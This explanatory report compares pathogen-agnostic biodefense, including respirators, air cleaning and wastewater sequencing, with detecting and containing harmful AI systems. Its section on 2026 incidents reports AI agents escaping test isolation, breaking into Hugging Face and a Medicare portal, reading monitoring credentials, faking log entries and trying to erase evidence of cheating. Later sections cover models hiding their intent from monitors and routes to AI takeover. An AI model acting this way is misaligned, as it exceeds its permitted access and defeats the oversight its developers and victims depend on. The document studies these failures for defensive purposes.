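Because far-UVC lamps shine on people, safety rules limit how bright they can be. In 2022 the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, whose limits many US workplaces follow, raised its eight-hour limit for 222-nanometer light. The limit had been about 23 millijoules per square centimeter, and it rose to 161 for the eyes and 479 for the skin. International guidelines stayed near the old figure at the time. Eadie and colleagues kept their lamps within the new limit for skin. Under the old limit, lamps would have to be much dimmer and would clean the air more slowly.

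Far-UVC also turns a little of the oxygen in the air into ozone, which irritates the lungs. Ozone reacts with chemicals from cleaning products and perfumes to form other pollutants, including fine particles. Ventilation removes ozone, so it builds up most in poorly ventilated rooms, where extra disinfection would also help most. A small rise in ozone would be a minor concern in a lethal pandemic, but it matters more when lamps run every day for years in schools and offices. Yet widespread permanent installation is what would make far-UVC available at the start of an outbreak. Snyder-Beattie supports more studies and wider use, but he does not expect far-UVC to be everywhere within two years.

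### How much protection would be enough

Patel and colleagues estimated what it would take to protect the 16 million Americans who keep power, water, food and other vital services running. In their fast scenario, an airborne disease kills everyone it infects, and cases double every 3.43 days, as COVID-19 cases did in Hubei province after the first lockdowns. Starting from one case, the disease would infect half of these workers by day 79. Even if the 100 Days Mission succeeded, vaccines for the whole population would take 130 days from the first death.

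Their model calculates how many microbes a worker inhales over the whole outbreak. Infected people breathe microbes into a room through their masks, air cleaning removes some, and the worker breathes in part of the rest through another mask. To keep the total below one infectious dose, the defenses must satisfy

*P*ᵢ × *P*ₒ × λ ≥ *c* × *V* × *r* / *x*

Here *P*ᵢ is the protection factor of the worker's mask, *P*ₒ is that of the infected people's masks, and λ is the air cleaning rate in eACH. On the other side, *c* is the number of infected people per cubic meter of room, *V* is the volume of air the worker breathes there during the outbreak, *r* is the number of microbes an infected person sheds per hour, and *x* is the number of microbes needed to infect someone.

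For an emergency responder who spends 100 hours in crowded rooms with one infected person for every 10 cubic meters, *c* × *V* is 10. Patel and colleagues set *r* at 10,000, somewhat above their estimate for the most contagious measles patients, and *x* at 1, so the right-hand side is 100,000. Two valveless respirators with a factor of 200 each together provide a factor of 40,000, and air cleaning has to provide the remaining factor of 2.5.

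The same formula shows how much depends on a good fit.

| Protection factor of each mask | Combined factor | Air cleaning needed (eACH) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40,000 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 40 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Good ventilation and filters can provide 10 equivalent air changes per hour (eACH). At the regulators' factor of 10, the room would need more than five times as much cleaning as Eadie and colleagues got from their lamps. Patel and colleagues therefore recommend stockpiling equipment to test how well respirators fit.

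A worker who exactly meets the requirement still inhales one infectious dose on average. If doses arrive at random, about 63 percent of such workers would inhale at least one. Patel and colleagues aim to keep at least half of the vital workforce healthy, which is possible only if most workers are less exposed than the emergency responder in the example.

The equipment is fairly cheap. Sixteen million respirators would cost $400 million if the government bought them over several years, or $800 million if it bought them within one year. Cleaning the air in all the workplaces would take about 10 million portable units like the box-fan filter, which would cost another $500 million to $1 billion. These figures exclude storage and replacement.

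RAND's analysis supports Snyder-Beattie's view that a physical defense is plausible, but it is not fully independent of that view. Open Philanthropy helped fund the analysis, and Patel and colleagues thank two researchers whose work underlies *The Four Pillars*. RAND states that donors have no influence on its findings.

Nobody has yet shown that the whole combination works. Patel and colleagues propose testing it in isolated military barracks, some with full protection and some without, and tracking ordinary infections such as influenza. If influenza still spread in the protected barracks, the plan would need reworking. If it didn't spread, the result would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the pathogen in the scenario is far more contagious.

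### People who do not wear their masks

Patel and colleagues assume that everyone cooperates, so that vital workers never take their respirators off indoors at work and everybody else avoids contact outside the household. Snyder-Beattie expects people to come close to this if infection means almost certain death. He thinks COVID-19 was deadly enough to do great harm but not frightening enough to make people take every necessary precaution. SARS killed a much larger share of the people it infected, and people took stricter precautions.

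Fear doesn't solve every problem with masks. A beard breaks the seal, moisture collects inside the mask, and health workers dislike talking through it. Fear may also keep vital workers at home, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that absences would probably be significant in a real event.

Taking a respirator off even briefly can greatly reduce its average protection. If someone wearing a respirator with a protection factor of 100 takes it off for one percent of their time in contaminated air, they breathe in about as many particles during that one percent as during the other 99, so their average protection factor falls to about 50. If they take it off for 10 percent of the time, the factor is about 9. The combined protection of two people falls even further when they unmask together. If two colleagues take off their respirators at the same time for one percent of their shift, their combined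 factor falls from 10,000 to about 99.

An outbreak can shrink even if a minority of people never wear a mask. If a disease has a reproduction number of 3 without masks and everyone mixes evenly, the outbreak shrinks only if more than two thirds of the population always wear respirators with a factor of 100. If only half wear them and the rest never do, an infected person without a mask still infects about 1.5 others, nearly all of them also unmasked, so the outbreak keeps growing among people without masks. For a disease as contagious as measles, with a reproduction number of around 15, more than 93 percent would have to wear respirators. Real populations would need a higher share, because people unmask at home and those who refuse masks often spend time together.

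All of this assumes that people know they have a reason to wear masks. If a pathogen spread for months without symptoms, the respirators would go unused until the plan's detection pillar triggered an alert.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of each, with right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. A mirror bacterium would be an artificial organism made of the opposite forms. Nobody is known to have built one, but some scientists had been working toward it before they recognized the danger.

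Immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, and they might fail to notice or break down mirror versions. A mirror bacterium could infect people, many animals and even plants. The viruses and microscopic predators that normally limit bacteria could not attack it effectively, so it might persist in soil and dust. But it could use fewer nutrients and would adapt more slowly than ordinary bacteria. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic at more than 10 percent but probably not more than 80. He estimates that all US antibiotic production, including what farms use, could protect only about a tenth of the population.

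A respirator would still filter out mirror bacteria, but it would reduce exposure to bacteria from the environment by a factor of only 100. The factor of 10,000 is possible when a disease spreads between people and both the infected person and the exposed person wear respirators. Keeping away from other people would not help much, because the bacteria could blow in from an infected tree. Snyder-Beattie thinks there is a decent chance that a factor of 100 would be enough. If the concentration outdoors were higher, people might have to improvise, for instance by using a vacuum cleaner to push filtered air into a hood worn over the respirator.

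Buildings would be the harder problem, because people would need somewhere to eat and sleep without a respirator, possibly for a year or longer. One solution is positive pressure, in which a fan blows filtered air into a building so that air flows outward through any cracks. Laboratories already use clean rooms to keep alive mice that have no working immune system, and David Vetter, a boy with a severe immune deficiency, lived for 12 years in sterile rooms and a plastic enclosure. Finland and Switzerland have enough shelters for their whole populations, and these are built to keep out biological agents, but the two countries have only about 0.2 percent of the world's people.

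Snyder-Beattie suggests adapting ordinary houses to protect more people. About 60 percent of US homes have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a HEPA filter, and fiberglass insulation might serve as improvised filter material. He told 80,000 Hours that the idea still worked only in theory. Patel and colleagues recommend buying equipment for the fast pandemic, but they are more cautious about a pathogen that saturates the environment, for which they recommend building and testing prototype shelters and studying how well full-body suits perform. Shelters would not save crops or wild animals, even if they protected people.

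Prevention is therefore much more important for mirror bacteria than for an ordinary respiratory virus, and it also looks more achievable. Some scientists estimate that making a mirror bacterium would cost around $500 million, more than a hundred times what Aum Shinrikyo spent each year on its chemical and biological weapons. Almost all scientists in the field now oppose making one, and Snyder-Beattie thinks their opposition has already cut the risk by a factor of two to four.

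### What is in storage

In 2025 Patel and colleagues knew of no large US stockpile of valveless elastomeric respirators. No major valveless model existed before 2020. The Strategic National Stockpile ran a pilot program to buy and distribute some in 2021, but public information about its contents does not show whether it still holds any. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how much had changed by late 2026. Respirators with valves are more common, and adapters could filter the exhaled air.

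Patel and colleagues also found no evidence that there are enough portable air cleaners. A 2023 standard from the main US association of ventilation engineers sets higher targets for controlling airborne infection, and air quality may improve gradually as building owners adopt it. Far-UVC lamps remain scarce and expensive.

Part of the reason is how the government funds biodefense. The policy paper *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, from rebuilding.tech, criticizes rules that reserve some of the money for countermeasures that are mostly drugs and vaccines. There are exceptions, such as a BARDA grant that helped develop the valveless respirator Snyder-Beattie showed in his interview. But in 2025 he was still looking for someone to run the nonprofit that would make and distribute such respirators, and for at least one person to work full-time on improvised shelters.

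## Detecting outbreaks and detecting AI incidents

Respirators go unused until someone notices an outbreak, which can take decades. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that HIV spread for more than 50 years before scientists discovered it in the 1980s. People infected with HIV usually feel well for years.

Most disease surveillance starts with sick people. Doctors in Wuhan noticed COVID-19 fairly quickly this way, after a few dozen cases of severe pneumonia. Finding a pathogen that spreads without noticeable symptoms requires looking for the pathogen itself in places where many people leave traces of it.

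### Reading everything in a sample

The standard test for a known pathogen is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies one chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. It is cheap and sensitive, but the laboratory has to know which stretch to look for. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample. With sewage, it works like this:

1. Technicians collect a sample at a treatment plant, which may receive the waste of hundreds of thousands of people.
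2. They extract the genetic material, and a machine reads hundreds of millions or even billions of short fragments, called reads.
3. Software compares the reads with databases of known organisms. A read in which part of a known virus runs into unrelated genetic material may be a sign of engineering.
4. The software counts how often each sequence appears in successive samples and flags those that keep growing.

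The last step can find a pathogen that is in no database. Sewage is full of unfamiliar sequences, mostly from harmless bacteria and the viruses that infect them, but one that doubles every few days in several cities is cause for alarm. Analysts need several samples to detect this growth, because a rise from four reads to eight may be chance.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also samples travelers, collecting nasal swabs from volunteers at airports and wastewater from aircraft. Its program found one lineage of the Omicron variant, BA.3, about six weeks before anyone else in North America reported it. A swab contains far more of a respiratory virus than the same amount of sewage, but it covers only one person. If 0.1 percent of travelers are infected, the chance that *n* random swabs include at least one from an infected traveler is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is 63 percent for 1,000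 swabs and 95 percent for 3,000. Indoor air samplers can cover everyone in a room, but they collect very little genetic material.

Mirror bacteria would probably escape all of these methods. Sequencing relies on natural enzymes that copy ordinary DNA but cannot copy its mirror image. Detecting mirror bacteria would take other methods, such as mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their weight, or electron microscopy.

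### BioWatch

The United States has tested outdoor air for known agents since 2003 through BioWatch, a Department of Homeland Security program. BioWatch draws air through filters in more than 30 metropolitan areas. Workers usually collect the filters once a day, and laboratories use PCR to test them for a short list of agents, including the bacteria that cause anthrax, plague and tularemia. A result arrives 12 to 36 hours after an agent is released.

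Through 2014, BioWatch laboratories found genetic material from a listed agent 149 times, and none of these detections came from an attack. Some listed bacteria, or their close relatives, live naturally in soil. In 2014 the Department of Homeland Security canceled a faster, automated version of BioWatch. The next year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded that the department lacked reliable information about what BioWatch could detect.

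BioWatch is meant to detect a large outdoor release. If someone infected a few people indoors with a contagious virus, its filters would probably collect nothing. BioWatch's record also shows how false alarms weaken a warning system, because officials who have only seen harmless positives have good reason to wait for confirmation, and waiting uses up the time the system is supposed to save.

### What sequencing costs

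The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a program of the nonprofit SecureBio, studies how much sequencing it takes to find a new virus in sewage. Its *Predicting Virus Relative Abundance in Wastewater* defines RA(1%) as the share of all sequencing reads that come from a virus when 1 percent of people are infected, or when 1 percent caught it during the past week. The lower the share, the more reads a laboratory needs. If RA(1%) is one in ten million and analysts want 100 matching reads before they trust a signal, they need a billion reads. The observatory's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* describes how to get from RA(1%) to a cost.

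Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated the measure for 11 human viruses by combining sequencing data from four studies with estimates of how many people had each infection. In an early version of their work, they estimated that the average yearly cost of detecting a virus at 1 percent incidence was about $19,000 for one like norovirus and $2.9 million for one like SARS-CoV-2. Norovirus infects the gut, so large amounts of it end up in sewage. The respiratory viruses that planners worry about most are much more expensive to detect in sewage.

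The results also varied widely between studies, even for the same virus. The researchers suspect differences in how sewers carry waste and how laboratories process it, so a cost measured in one city may be a poor estimate for another. Laboratories can save money by using probes to pull out the genetic material of chosen viruses before sequencing. But the probes may make laboratories less likely to find unexpected viruses, and finding those is the main reason to use metagenomic sequencing. Psomopoulos (2026) also lists practical obstacles, including the need for skilled staff and the variable makeup of the samples.

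### Thirty days of warning

Snyder-Beattie's plan is to detect any new pathogen by the time 0.1 percent of people have caught it. If infections double every three days, that leaves ten doublings, or about 30 days, before nearly everyone is infected. In general, if a share *p* has been infected and infections double every *d* days, the time left is *d* × log₂(1/*p*) days.

| Share infected at detection | Doublings left | Days left, doubling every 3 days | Days left, doubling every 6 days |
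|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.01% | 13.3 | 40 | 80 |

With the faster virus, detecting an outbreak when a tenth as many people have been infected gains only ten days and takes roughly ten times as much sequencing. Faster processing also gains time. If collecting, sequencing and analyzing a sample takes nine days, a virus that had infected 0.1 percent of people when the sample was taken will have infected 0.8 percent when the result arrives. Cutting that delay by a week would gain almost as much time as sequencing ten times as deeply.

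The cost estimates can be roughly extended to this target. When infections double every three days, about four fifths of them happened in the past week, so when 0.1 percent of people have been infected in total, weekly incidence is about 0.08 percent. Detection at that level would take about 12 times as much sequencing as at 1 percent. If costs rise in proportion, the $2.9 million for a virus like SARS-CoV-2 becomes about $36 million a year. Snyder-Beattie's plan allows up to about $100 million a year for detection. Whether this is enough depends on how many places need such deep sequencing and how far prices continue to fall.

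These figures treat the world as one evenly mixed population, but an outbreak usually starts in one place. In a monitored city of 10 million people, 0.1 percent is 10,000 infections. Those would have to double almost 20 more times to reach 8 billion, which would take about 59 days. If the outbreak began in a place without monitoring, the warning might not come until infected travelers reached a monitored one.

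### AI incidents in 2026

There is no equivalent of sewage testing for finding out whether an AI system is doing harm. Detection depends mainly on the developer that runs the system and on the organizations it might attack. Both had to detect real intrusions in 2026, when AI agents broke into outside computer systems while working for their own developers.

The best-documented case began at OpenAI with ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Some agents were mistakenly given impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message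 board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several earlier warnings. By late May an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5 another alarm led them to an internal server that agents had taken over. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. By the next day agents were on the internet again, and from July 11 to 13 they broke into Hugging Face.

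Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through a combination of signals in security records that it sorts with language models. It cut off the agents' access on July 13. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked the company, but Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that the attackers were its own agents until July 20, after a further alarm about its internal network.

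That alarm came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI reported that by July 23 it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but it then found another version running and shut that down on July 29.

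An intrusion into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, went unnoticed for far longer. On June 18, an internal OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got past blocks on the portal and read non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs.

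On September 10 OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also ask why the government's systems had missed the breach.

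| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | July 11 to 13 | June 18 |
| Victim notices | By July 13 | September 11, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI discovers its agents' role | July 20 | By August 12 |
| OpenAI notifies the victim | July 20 | September 10 |
| Public announcement | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | September 23 by the prime minister |
| Containment | July 13 at Hugging Face, July 19 to 29 at OpenAI | Agency starts checking the flaw on September 14 |

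Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that 84 days passed between the Medicare intrusion and OpenAI's email to the agency. At most 55 of those days passed before OpenAI knew about the intrusion, and at least 29 passed afterward. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it spent the delay after learning of the intrusion "validating and investigating the facts".

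Anthropic had a similar problem. On July 30, it disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. The disclosure therefore came at least three months after the earliest test.

### Alarms and decisions

OpenAI's tools gave a usable warning two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. This may be partly because ExploitGym is supposed to make agents hack, so signs of hacking are easy to dismiss as part of the test. BioWatch has a similar weakness, since the bacteria it looks for also occur naturally. In both cases, people need to decide in advance how to respond to an ambiguous alarm.

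OpenAI has since written such a rule. It is extending automated monitoring of its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write as they work, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On June 27 the staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have to show that it was safe to continue. However, a pause can only stop what is still running on the company's own machines.

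OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company already knew what had happened when it made the estimate, which made the relevant signs easier to recognize. A better test would be to use the monitoring on a new kind of incident.

### Samples and logs

Any pathogen that spreads widely has to make many copies of its genetic material. Anyone with a sample and a sequencing machine can look for this material, without permission from whoever released the pathogen. A country that tests wastewater from arriving aircraft may discover an outbreak that another government is hiding. Most of the evidence of an AI incident, by contrast, is in logs that belong to the developer and the victim, and outsiders can see only what those two choose to share.

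METR's investigation shows both the value and the limits of such access. Three investigators, one of them from the research organization Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and read transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. OpenAI agreed to this voluntarily, limited the investigation to a set period and seven questions, and could remove non-public information. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its findings.

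A commenter on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary. METR itself has argued for deeper investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would also examine whether particular training caused the behavior and whether the developer's remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

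Logs have a large advantage over sewage samples because a developer can record everything its agents do and search the records again when it learns what to look for. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion this way almost two months later, when the portal's owner still knew nothing about it. Even a good sewage sample contains only a tiny share of the genetic material that passed through the sewer, and sewage that nobody collected can't be tested later. Detection could therefore become much more thorough than anything in biology for models that run on a developer's own computers.

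The logs of the Hugging Face attack were incomplete. METR estimates that its transcripts covered just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. The gap arose partly because some records disappeared when the agents' working environments reset. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while the system ran another. All the faked entries METR found were small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

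The volume of records is also a problem. Most of METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators had AI agents analyze them, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. They said the agents were often unreliable. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

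Complete logs also exist only where someone wants to keep them. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on private hardware can switch logging off. The victim then has only its own records, which may not identify the model, as Hugging Face discovered. By contrast, a criminal who released a virus could not stop infected people from shedding it into the sewers.

### Systems that know they are watched

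An AI system might change its behavior in response to monitoring, whereas a virus does not change its behavior when a laboratory starts sequencing sewage. The ExploitGym agents believed that a grader would check their transcripts for cheating, and many of them worked on ways to fake or erase the evidence. OpenAI had not set up a grader to make this check.

Models can also often recognize a test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

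Chain-of-thought monitoring would have worked on the ExploitGym agents because they wrote openly about what they were doing, but agents may not remain so open. Researchers at OpenAI showed in 2025 that a model trained not to express an intention to cheat could learn to hide the intention and continue cheating. Monitoring actions depends less on the system's honesty. OpenAI is adding digital tripwires, which are decoys meant to expose an intruder who touches them, and Hugging Face detected its intruders from what they did on its computers. Such methods come closest to pathogen-agnostic detection, although an agent that suspected a decoy could avoid it.

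### Duties to report

By December 2026, some developers had a legal duty to report AI incidents. In the European Union, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, gives providers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

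California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke deception and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent's reading of unpublished health statistics would probably fall outside both this definition and the European definition of a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour limit, takes effect in January 2027. The Australian government plans to introduce its own AI safety legislation that year.

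OpenAI also reports some incidents voluntarily. On September 16 it published a framework for reporting misaligned behavior, along with six cases. The Medicare breach was not among them, although OpenAI had known about it for at least a month. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI puts cases affecting outsiders on its "Slow Track" for security reasons. Delaying publication can be sensible until a flaw is fixed, but the owner of the affected system needs to know at once.

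Such deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident. A 15-day limit would have roughly halved the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but it would not have shortened the weeks before that, when the evidence was in OpenAI's logs and nobody had looked for it. Developers would have to search their logs routinely to shorten that period, and none of these laws sets a timetable for doing so.

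## Whether AI attacks share a physical weak point

An alarm is useful only if the people who receive it can respond effectively. They can put on respirators against an unknown airborne virus because every such virus has to reach somebody's lungs. The third premise of the argument that AI lacks a backstop is that the ways capable AI systems could cause harm don't share a step that people could block.

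Every AI system needs chips, electricity and some way to affect the world, so this premise is too strong as worded. But defenders can rarely cut a harmful system off from any of these without cutting off many people too, so these needs are much harder to exploit than a pathogen's need to enter a body.

### What a pathogen and an AI system cannot avoid

An airborne pathogen has to survive in the air between one person and the next and then get into the second person's body. Filters, far-UVC and glycol vapors make the first step harder, and a respirator blocks the second. These defenses still let people breathe the air, and they don't have to distinguish dangerous microbes from harmless ones because nobody needs to inhale either kind.

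A harmful AI system needs several things at once, and it has alternatives for most of them.

| What the system needs | What defenders could do | Who else needs it | How the system might respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Seize them or switch them off | Everyone who uses computers, including the defenders | Copy itself to other machines |
| Electricity | Cut the supply | Homes, hospitals, water companies | Move to a place that still has power |
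| Communication | Disconnect networks | Banks, emergency services | Use another channel, or prepare instructions in advance |
| A means of acting on the world | Guard accounts, laboratories, machines and people | The people who work with them | Choose a less guarded target |

Chips look like the best candidate for a common weak point, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips. Some proposed treaties against superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every domain, would therefore track AI chips and limit how much computation anyone can use for training, to prevent a dangerous system from being built. Running a model after it is trained takes far less hardware. A single server with eight AI chips can run DeepSeek's R1, one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025. Such a server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, roughly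 the average consumption of eight American homes. A system that ran thousands of copies of itself would be easier to notice, but a few copies could run unnoticed among ordinary computers.

### Why these needs are hard to exploit

A data center may run a harmful system and a hospital's records on neighboring machines. To stop only the harmful system, defenders have to know which one it is, so they lose the main advantage of a pathogen-agnostic defense. They could disconnect everything, but Vermeer concluded that cutting networks would severely disrupt essential services and probably still not be fully effective.

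Anything that kills people has to affect their bodies, but that doesn't give AI attacks a shared physical weak point. Bullets, poisons and pathogens all have to reach the body, yet no single barrier stops all three. Some attacks don't deliver anything to the body. If an AI system shut down a region's electricity for months, people could die from a lack of water, food and medicine, and nothing they wore would protect them.

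The number of routes also matters. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a "many-to-one" problem, in which defenders have to secure many weaknesses while an attacker needs only one success. Suppose an AI system could take over by any of twenty routes, and defenders have an independent 99 percent chance of blocking each one. They block all twenty with probability 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. At 95 percent per route, the figure falls to about 36 percent. Defenders must also obey laws that a hostile system can ignore.

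This kind of arithmetic can favor defenders too, because a single route usually has several steps. An attack that needs ten independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, works only 11 percent of the time. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Vermeer argues that causing human extinction would not be easy even for a hostile AI system. But an attacker that can retry or replace a failed step has much better odds than 11 percent.

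AI systems can already adapt to countermeasures. When OpenAI rebuilt the server that its agents had taken over in July 2026 and resumed its tests, the agents were back on the internet by the next day. After release, a virus changes only by evolution.

### When an AI system plans a biological attack

A pathogen designed by an AI system still has to get through the same filters and respirators as a natural one. The AI's intelligence may make the disease more lethal or less familiar, but it doesn't help the particles get through.

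Respirators also have no software to attack. An AI system could interfere with their production or spread false claims so that people refuse to wear them, but it could not hack a respirator already in someone's cupboard. This is another reason to distribute equipment before an emergency.

Biodefense is therefore a countermeasure against one particularly important kind of AI attack. A contagious disease multiplies by itself, so it could let a small group, or an AI system that controls few machines, do worldwide damage. An AI system blocked from this route could still switch to another, but many of the alternatives would require it to control far more equipment or people.

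### Limits on any intelligence

Like respirators, some computer security defenses depend very little on how clever the attacker is. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* (2025), propose building safeguards against superintelligence on limits that cleverness does little to overcome. They developed the idea at RAND and present it as a hypothesis for engineers to test.

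Vermeer and Heitzenrater take their method from security engineering. Engineers start with primitives, basic building blocks that rest on mathematics or physics, such as a cipher. They combine these into protocols, which set out who sends what to whom, and add practices that keep the protocols usable. A threat model defines what the attacker can do. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat superintelligence as an extreme threat model and look in computation, information theory and the manipulation of the physical world for primitives that would withstand it.

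Encryption relies on limits to computation. A typical key is 256 bits long, so it has 2^256 possible values. *Governable AI* (2025) gives an example in which each of the world's 8 billion people contributes a 128-core processor and each core tests 3 billion keys a second. Together, the processors would test about 3 × 10^21 keys a second and take about 6 × 10^47 years on average to find the right one.

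According to *Governable AI*, even an infinitely intelligent AI system could do no better than try every key, as long as the cipher's mathematical assumptions hold and the key stays secret. However, nobody has proved that the standard ciphers have no shortcut. Some widely used systems depend on the difficulty of splitting large numbers into prime factors, and mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could do this quickly.

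Limits to computation also rule out less than they seem to. If a problem is NP-hard, probably no method can solve every large case in a reasonable time, but *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that a particular case may still be easy. For example, finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard, yet mathematicians have found the provably shortest route through more than 80,000 points. The essayist Gwern adds in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that a small advantage in intelligence can have large practical effects even when computing power brings diminishing returns. Encryption is a better basis for defense than most hard problems because its designers generate cases that seem hard for everyone.

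Physical limits also restrict prediction. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* considers a mind with unlimited computing power and memory that still obeys physical law. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only about 20 days. An AI system whose plan depended on such events could not foresee them all, but it could watch what happened and adjust.

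### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their approach with two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange a message that an AI adversary called AIvan wants to read. As AIvan gains abilities, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob add defenses:

1. They keep their keys offline, out of reach of anyone who breaks into their computers.
2. They put their equipment inside Faraday shielding, a conducting enclosure that blocks radio signals.
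3. They switch to post-quantum algorithms, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers.
4. They use a one-time pad, a secret key made of random characters, as long as the message, which they use once and destroy.

The one-time pad is the only one of these ciphers that doesn't depend on a mathematical problem being hard. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the word STOP, and they share the random letters QXBK as a key. Counting A as 0, B as 1 and so on, she adds each key letter to the matching letter of the message, going back to A after Z. The result is IQPZ, and Bob subtracts the key to recover STOP. If AIvan intercepts IQPZ, it can't tell which four-letter message Alice sent, because the key QXBK gives STOP, the key MQHG gives WAIT, and exactly one key gives each of the other possible messages.

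All the keys are equally likely, so AIvan learns only the length of the message. Seeing the coded text *c* does not change the probability of any message *m*, so P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*). The mathematician Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s, and it is true however much computing power the adversary has.

The proof requires Alice and Bob to follow the rules exactly. During the Second World War, the Soviet Union issued some duplicate pads by mistake, and American codebreakers used them to read all or part of about 3,000 secret messages. The codebreakers exploited a false assumption, not an error in the mathematics. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) predicts that a very capable AI system would likewise be more likely to find unforeseen ways to undermine the assumptions behind a limit than to break the limit itself.

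Alice and Bob also have to deliver the pads securely in advance, which would be impractical for most of the world's communications. And the pad only keeps messages secret, so AIvan could still cut the cable or attack something that doesn't depend on what the message says.

### Five people and one argument

AIvan might persuade Alice to reveal the message. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people side channels, meaning ways around a security protocol. They argue that persuasion could fail or be detected, and that defenders can make it harder through multi-party authorization, which requires several people to approve an important action.

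Cryptography can enforce such a rule. In the simplest version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Five people each receive one point from elsewhere on the line. Any two can redraw the line and find the secret, but one person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. With more complicated curves, the scheme can require three, four or all five people.

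If an AI system has a 30 percent chance of persuading each of five people, and their decisions are independent, its chance of persuading all five is 0.3^5, or about 0.24 percent. If it approaches them one at a time, there is also a 70 percent chance that the first person refuses, and that person can then warn the others.

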